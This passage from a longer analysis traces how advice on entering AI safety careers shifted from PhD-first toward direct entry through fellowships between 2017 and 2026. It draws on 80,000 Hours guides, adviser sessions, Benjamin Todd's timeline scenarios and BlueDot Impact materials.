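A fellowship can meet this need if it places people in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank involved in real negotiations. Employers told Teichman that such placements are far more valuable than policy projects fellows complete on their own. A governance fellowship that ends in a research paper would therefore help Hanna understand the questions and show that she can write, but it would not fix her main weakness.

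Government experience isn't always an advantage either. Several people in AI safety told one public health worker, whose career of more than 20 years had been mostly in American federal, state and local government, that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. They said this in general conversations about moving into the field, and employers hiring for policy jobs may well take a different view.

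Automation is also less of a threat to this route. Teichman's interviewees expected jobs that depend on dealing with people to become more important, and much of governance work is explaining technical matters to officials in meetings and memos. Hanna already has the technical knowledge, but none of her three offers would give her experience explaining it to officials. If she wanted to work in policy, she would do better to look for a post in government or a program that places people there.

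## What advisers told newcomers from 2017 to 2026

Most newcomers learn what employers in the field want from career guides and advisers, and few talk to a hiring manager before they apply. 80,000 Hours has published advice on technical AI safety careers since at least 2015 and later rewrote its main guide, so its texts are the best record of when and how far advice moved toward direct entry.

### The written guides

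In June 2017, 80,000 Hours published a career review of machine learning PhDs. In November 2018 it added a podcast episode titled "PhD or programming?" and a guide, written with Catherine Olsson of Google Brain, for people who wanted to enter AI safety as engineers. Newcomers could therefore read about alternatives to the PhD three years before MATS began, although in 2018 the alternative was an engineering job.

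In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Carey, an AI safety researcher, suggested applying for internships at safety organisations or a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He advised people who couldn't get one to look for ordinary machine learning jobs or internships, and failing that to consider a master's degree. If none of this worked, they could spend three months reproducing published papers. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' advisers gave much the same advice, to try the field first and prepare elsewhere if turned down, though by then there were far more places to try.

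A PhD was still the default advice for people who wanted to do research. In *AI Safety researcher career review*, Todd (2021) reposted a guide in which 80,000 Hours wrote that the first step "is usually to pursue a PhD in machine learning at a good school". The post is dated 23 November 2021 but links to a guide from mid-2022, so someone must have revised the text later. The sentence about the PhD was there by August 2023, when a reader quoted and questioned it.

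80,000 Hours usually recommended starting with a PhD, for two reasons. Universities and DeepMind, which had a large share of the best research jobs, were likely to require one, and the degree also kept other careers open. People who preferred engineering could do a master's or train in industry. The guide named no fellowship or bootcamp. None of the three people it profiled had finished a PhD. Olsson had started one on human vision, and Chris Olah, who went on to lead interpretability research at Anthropic, had no degree. Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job.

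#### Research leads and contributors

The 2021 post links to Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, which he wrote around May and June 2022. He gave different advice to research leads and research contributors, a division he adapted from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. A PhD was still "the default path" for anyone who wanted to lead research. Contributors didn't need one, and he thought universities were generally a poor place to learn machine learning engineering.

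His explanation was mostly about employers. DeepMind required a PhD for its research scientists but not for its research engineers. At Anthropic and OpenAI the two jobs were becoming less distinct, partly because those companies cared less about PhDs as a signal and partly because their research depended more on engineering. The passage adapted from Shah mentions ten people without PhDs who, in April 2022, were leading research and clearly deserved funding, but adds that several of them might still do much better work in five years if they got a PhD.

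Rogers-Smith also reported wide disagreement over how good PhDs are. He attributed most of it to differing views on how well a PhD trains research taste, and less to differing AI timelines. A PhD looked bad if AGI was five years away, but the delay mattered less with fifteen years.

He discussed the new programs only briefly in his guide. He recommended Redwood's MLAB for learning to code neural networks and described MATS as a structured way to absorb one researcher's view of the problem, useful for people testing whether they suited conceptual work. Applications to both had closed by the time he finished writing.

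In 2023, 80,000 Hours replaced its PhD-first guide with *AI safety technical research career review*. The organisation acknowledged basing much of the new guide on Rogers-Smith's and kept his division between leads and contributors. The table compares the two versions with the page as it stood in August 2026.

| | Older guide, 2021–22 | 2023 guide | Same page, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | A machine learning PhD; engineers can train in industry | A PhD for research leads; engineering jobs for contributors | Unchanged |
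| What the field lacks | People able to use the available funding | Managers | Unchanged |
| Time needed | Not given | Possibly several years, but sometimes under a year | Unchanged |
| When AI might transform society | In the next few decades | Plausibly by the end of the 2030s | Unchanged |

The change in the second row probably matters as much as the one in the first. If a field has money but lacks capable people, a newcomer can help by becoming capable in whatever way suits her, but if it lacks managers, she also needs to learn to work with little management. 80,000 Hours listed this as the first drawback of the career.

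80,000 Hours used the phrase "in less than a year" about exceptionally talented people who moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields. The phrase can easily be misread as a promise of direct entry, but a physicist who retrains in eight months has already spent years preparing elsewhere. For a new graduate, the relevant estimate is possibly several years.

80,000 Hours edited the page between 2023 and 2026 but left this advice unchanged. It replaced "labs" with "companies" and updated the names of some organisations. It also slightly softened a warning about internships in AI safety, such as those at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2023 it wrote that these had disadvantages, because publishing could be harder and mentoring more limited, and by 2026 it had changed this to say there were "sometimes" disadvantages.

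Fellowships still get little attention on the 2026 page. It recommends ARENA as a good course for empirical research. MATS gets one sentence, about what its mentors work on, in a list of ways to gain experience that also includes software internships and reproducing papers. The passage on the three leading AI companies mentions internships at DeepMind and the residency at OpenAI, but no program at Anthropic, which had taken more than 200 fellows by then. The page may be out of date, since its estimate of 300 people in technical safety is from 2022. Even so, people who looked up 80,000 Hours' advice on technical research in the summer of 2026 would have found roughly the same advice as in 2023.

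Following the older guide, Hanna would have chosen the PhD. Rogers-Smith would have asked whether she mainly wanted to do research, and whether any job on offer would give her better mentoring than her supervisor. Using the 2023 guide, she would have considered whether she wanted to lead research or carry it out, and worried less about timelines than about her fit with the particular PhD. With two papers and a good PhD offer, she could easily have made the same decision under all three. A classmate who liked engineering and had no papers would have got much more encouragement to skip the PhD after 2022 than before.

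### What advisers say on calls

Abigail Hoskin, who led an online question-and-answer session for 80,000 Hours' advising team, stressed that an adviser on a call can respond to one person, while a general guide has to suit thousands of readers. She wrote that advisers help people think through their own choices rather than pass on the organisation's official views. The session took place on 13 September, probably in 2023. The post gives no year, but Hoskin refers to a recent podcast episode, 80k After Hours' *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (2023), which came out on 6 September that year.

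One reader who had applied to more than five fellowships, with 6 to 31 applicants per place, asked what people in that position should do. The advisers agreed that a shortage of mentors made it less valuable for one more person to try to enter technical AI safety. They added that the shortage was much less severe for people who entered through universities or software engineering, which were "our top recommendations anyway", than for those who used "EA fellowships" (programs linked to effective altruism). They also suggested governance and other non-technical work.

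Another adviser, Huon Porteous, wrote that people often have to build career capital for a while before they have much impact, and that working for a time as a software or machine learning engineer would improve their chances and give them a solid plan B. So 80,000 Hours' advisers still publicly recommended preparing elsewhere a little over a year after MATS ran its first full-scale round.

They were partly answering someone whom the fellowships had already rejected. Elsewhere in the session, Hoskin and her colleagues told people to apply widely and to conclude little until about ten employers had rejected them without an interview. They thought building skills in industry first made sense only after that. Anyone who followed this advice would have tried to enter the field before going into industry to prepare, whichever route the advisers called their top recommendation.

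By 2025 fellowships had become part of the standard advice. In June, 80,000 Hours published *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a list of the 67 resources its advisers recommended most often, including fellowships, courses and articles. One of those advisers, Matt Beard, wrote the three-month guide of 2026, in which he advises people to apply first and prepare elsewhere if that fails. He says he repeats this advice on almost every call.

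These three texts are the best evidence of what advisers told people in private, and they favour direct entry more clearly than the organisation's main guide does. The evidence is limited, though, because different advisers wrote the texts for different purposes, and the 2025 list doesn't rank fellowships above other options. When a reader of the 2023 session asked what share of callers the team steered to each route, the advisers replied that they didn't keep such figures.

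The calls could matter a good deal, because there may be many of them and the advice given in them can change without any change to the website. One adviser said a full-time load was about 400 calls a year, with about two and a quarter hours of work on each. At that rate, the five advisers in the session would have made about 2,000 calls a year if all of them worked full-time.

### Todd's advice in May 2026

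Benjamin Todd had reposted the PhD-first guide in 2021, but he gave very different advice when Qureshi interviewed him on 7 May 2026. He described a standard set of steps, similar to those in Beard's guide, that people had used to change careers "in a matter of months". He told listeners to apply for as many jobs and fellowships as they could.

He built the advice around three scenarios, which 80,000 Hours sets out in its transcript:

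1. The people at the leading companies are right, and they have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. General human-level AI might follow in 2028, 2029 or 2030.
2. They are right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed. Shortages of computing power push the automated researcher into the early 2030s.
3. Today's methods stop improving fairly soon, or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

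Todd thinks most people should aim for a year a little later than the fastest scenario. A person's ability to help grows with experience, but the difference one person can make shrinks as more people join the field. He thinks the best year to aim for is the one where these two trends balance.

In a simple model, a person's impact in a given year is her ability multiplied by how much difference that ability can make. If the second factor falls by 20% a year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises her ability by more than 25%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A new graduate may improve that fast for a few years, but a senior official probably won't. Todd accordingly tells established people to concentrate on the short scenarios and younger people to aim for the middle one.

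In the middle scenario, AI would take over the work in the early 2030s, just as Hanna might be finishing her PhD. The software job or the fellowship would give her a few years of work before then. But Todd also told people with several offers to choose the best one, and he didn't say how to rank a fellowship against a PhD.

If nobody makes an offer, he recommends preparing elsewhere by spending one or two years learning a useful skill in a startup, in government or in another cause. People can also stay in their jobs and help by donating, explaining the risks to others or building political support for a pause in AI development.

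Todd was also addressing a wider audience than the older guide's readers. He said operations and communications were among the biggest shortages, that government needed people too, and that someone without an AI background could move into such work within a couple of months. Many of the people he had in mind already have a career, and a lawyer who joins an AI policy group after ten years in practice moves quickly because of that experience. So his advice changed less for someone like Hanna than the 2021 and 2026 texts suggest.

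### Advice from outside 80,000 Hours

BlueDot Impact's advice also moved toward faster entry. *Working in technical AI Safety*, an early careers guide on its AI Safety Fundamentals course website, encouraged readers to consider opportunities not directly focused on AI safety that could help them contribute in the long run. In 2026 BlueDot Impact hosted *Inside Pivotal*, an online event about getting into safety research fast, at which a codirector of the Pivotal fellowship explained what his program looks for. He was promoting his program as well as giving advice, so the event is better evidence of what BlueDot Impact thinks its audience wants than of what works.

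BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* advises people who already have a strong portfolio or technical skills to apply first and do a project later. It tells those several years into another career that they already have expertise that other people are spending months trying to get.

Individual researchers and job-seekers have written much of the remaining advice. The table orders some of their advice by how much preparation outside the field it involves.

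| Text | Main advice |
|---|---|
| *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, late 2024 | Test the work in a research program, then apply for a PhD to keep the option open |
| *How to be an AI safety research engineer* | Start with a fellowship if possible; degrees are slow |
| *Roadmap through AI safety programs*, 2026 | Climb from short programs to part-time and then full-time fellowships |
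| *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, late 2025 or after | Stop chasing entry-level places and start doing the work alone |

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* presents a fellowship as a step before a PhD that helps the reader decide whether to do one. It adds that people who applied then could wait until the course began in September 2025 to decide whether to go. Applying therefore required little more than the time to fill in the forms.

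The newest of these texts present the programs as the preparation. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* arranges them in levels. A beginner might start with a three-day hackathon or a week-long bootcamp, move on to an unpaid part-time fellowship to get a first strong result, and then apply to something like MATS. The fallbacks Carey suggested in 2019 were an ordinary engineering job, a master's degree, and three months of working through existing papers alone. Someone who follows the roadmap may prepare for as long, but almost entirely within the field.

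Students' plans seem to have changed less than the advice. A former PhD student wrote *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* because many students who wanted to work on AI safety were still planning to do one.

### Whether fellowships caused the change

Fellowships, shorter timelines and new kinds of job could each explain why advisers came to favour faster entry. All three arrived in the same few years, so we can't tell from their timing how much each one changed the advice. The reasons advisers gave at the time are more informative.

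| Adviser and date | Reason for entering sooner | What they made of fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers-Smith, mid-2022 | Engineering jobs that need no PhD, then timelines | Practice, or a test of fit |
| 80,000 Hours' guide, 2023 | The same jobs; gave little weight to timelines | Marginal |
| Jan Leike, by August 2023 | Too little time left for a PhD | Not mentioned |
| 80,000 Hours' advisers, September 2023 | None; preferred universities and software jobs | Too few places |
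| 80,000 Hours' list, June 2025 | None given | A common recommendation |
| Todd, May 2026 | Shorter timelines and a wider range of jobs | One of the main ways in |

80,000 Hours called a PhD the usual first step in its older guide but not in its 2023 one. The 2023 guide followed one by Rogers-Smith, who had explained exceptions to the PhD route by what Anthropic, OpenAI and other employers wanted. These companies were already hiring engineers into research teams when MATS had taken only a few dozen fellows, so fellowships can't have contributed much to the change in advice.

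Some later advice was urgent because of AI timelines. The reader who questioned the older guide in August 2023 quoted a recent 80,000 Hours interview with Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. Leike thought anyone about to start a PhD might not have enough time left, and advised, "You should just go work on the problem now." Five years earlier, he had been the guest on 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*.

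Timelines didn't settle the question, though. Within weeks of that comment, Alex Lawsen listed feeling that one must work on AI immediately among his ten career mistakes. He had already argued that whether to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines. Leike and Lawsen may have expected AGI at different dates, but they also had different people in mind. Leike had a team that could use capable people at once, while Lawsen had been advising people who mostly couldn't get such a job, and he worried about what they would settle for.

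A fellowship with a mentor and a stipend is a better alternative than most of Lawsen's callers had in 2023. Fellowships probably changed the advice mainly by giving people who already felt the urgency something to do about it, so an adviser could recommend moving quickly without sending a graduate off to study alone. By 2026 Todd was describing "more and more fellowships" that take people in for three months to two years. None of these advisers wrote that fellowships had changed their minds, so the connection is an inference from what they recommended and when.

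MATS ran its first full-scale round in summer 2022, and 80,000 Hours listed fellowships among its common recommendations in June 2025. In those three years MATS tripled in size, and early fellows found jobs or started organisations that advisers could point to. The delay is consistent with the growth of fellowships having changed the advice, but AI also improved very quickly over the same period, which would have pushed advisers in the same direction.

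The advice may have changed partly because different people were asking for it. In the 2023 session, the head of 80,000 Hours' website wrote that uncertainty about timelines affected its career advice, and that confidence in very short timelines would be a reason to focus on older audiences. An organisation that starts talking to 35-year-olds will more often recommend moving into the field immediately, even if its advice to 22-year-olds stays the same. Todd's interview, which mentions lawyers, historians and biosecurity engineers, also fits this explanation.

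### Whether anyone turned back

Here, a swing back means that an adviser who once favoured direct entry later makes preparing elsewhere the default. Advice to keep an outside job as a fallback doesn't count, because the adviser still tells people to try the field first. Advice to take non-research jobs doesn't count either, since someone who goes straight into operations at a safety organisation has entered the field directly.

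None of the advisers whose work is discussed here has swung back.

| Adviser | Earlier advice | Latest advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' technical guide | PhD as the usual first step (2021–22) | PhD for research leads, engineering jobs for others (2026) |
| 80,000 Hours' advisers | Universities and software jobs preferred (2023) | Apply to the field first, then a year outside if needed (2026) |
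| Todd | Reposted the PhD-first guide (2021) | Apply within months, then one or two years outside if needed (2026) |
| BlueDot Impact | Consider work outside AI safety too (early careers guide) | Quick routes into research and generalist jobs (2026) |

80,000 Hours' written guide never made direct entry the default, so it had no such advice to reverse. The other three moved toward direct entry and had not moved back by 2026.

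The advisers who had favoured direct entry most strongly had the most room to change their minds. Neel Nanda still told people to "do it now" in 2025, though he allowed that a PhD is often the better place to learn to set a research agenda. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd called a PhD a strong option for many people, but he went on running MATS and adding places to it. Both still recommended direct entry for people near the hiring bar and a longer route for others. Adam Gleave argues that more people should do a PhD, but he was not a recent convert to that path, as he had been publishing advice on how to get a PhD since about 2020.

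Some recent advice tells rejected applicants to stop applying but still to enter the field directly. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* came from a job-seeker who spent about seven months of 2025 applying for jobs and fellowships, and concluded that entry-level positions had become practically impossible for entry-level people to get. The post advises others in that position who have short timelines, savings and enough self-discipline to stop applying entirely and do useful work of their own, rather than start a PhD or join a software company. This route is more direct than a fellowship but comes with less support.

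Advice also moved toward non-research work. In 2026, BlueDot Impact's online panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists* brought together people in operations and program jobs to explain how they got in and which organisations were hiring. One panelist had taken a break from a PhD at Columbia to work on AI safety full-time. Advisers who recommend this work are responding to the surplus of research fellows by pointing newcomers to a different way into the field.

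There are perhaps two to seven fellows for each suitable opening, which would be a good reason to return to the earlier advice. An adviser might well tell most graduates to spend two years elsewhere and come back with a skill that employers lack. Nobody has made this the default, perhaps partly because the places where people used to prepare are also getting less attractive. Junior office jobs may become scarcer as AI agents improve, and a PhD that starts in 2027 ends after the dates that worry Todd most.

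Advisers have had too little time to learn much from the results of advice that puts fellowships first. Most of that advice dates from 2025 and 2026, and people who followed it in the summer of 2026 may still be on fellowship extensions. By comparison, after 80,000 Hours corrected its advice on career capital in December 2017, it took about a year to notice that too many people were making the opposite mistake.

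A change of mind might also be hard to see from outside. An adviser who has lost confidence in fellowships can stop mentioning them on calls, and 80,000 Hours can rewrite a web page without saying what it removed. People who run programs have a reason not to publish a retraction. 80,000 Hours would be the most likely to announce a change, since it lists its own mistakes in public, and its advisers still tell people to apply first in their most recent guide.
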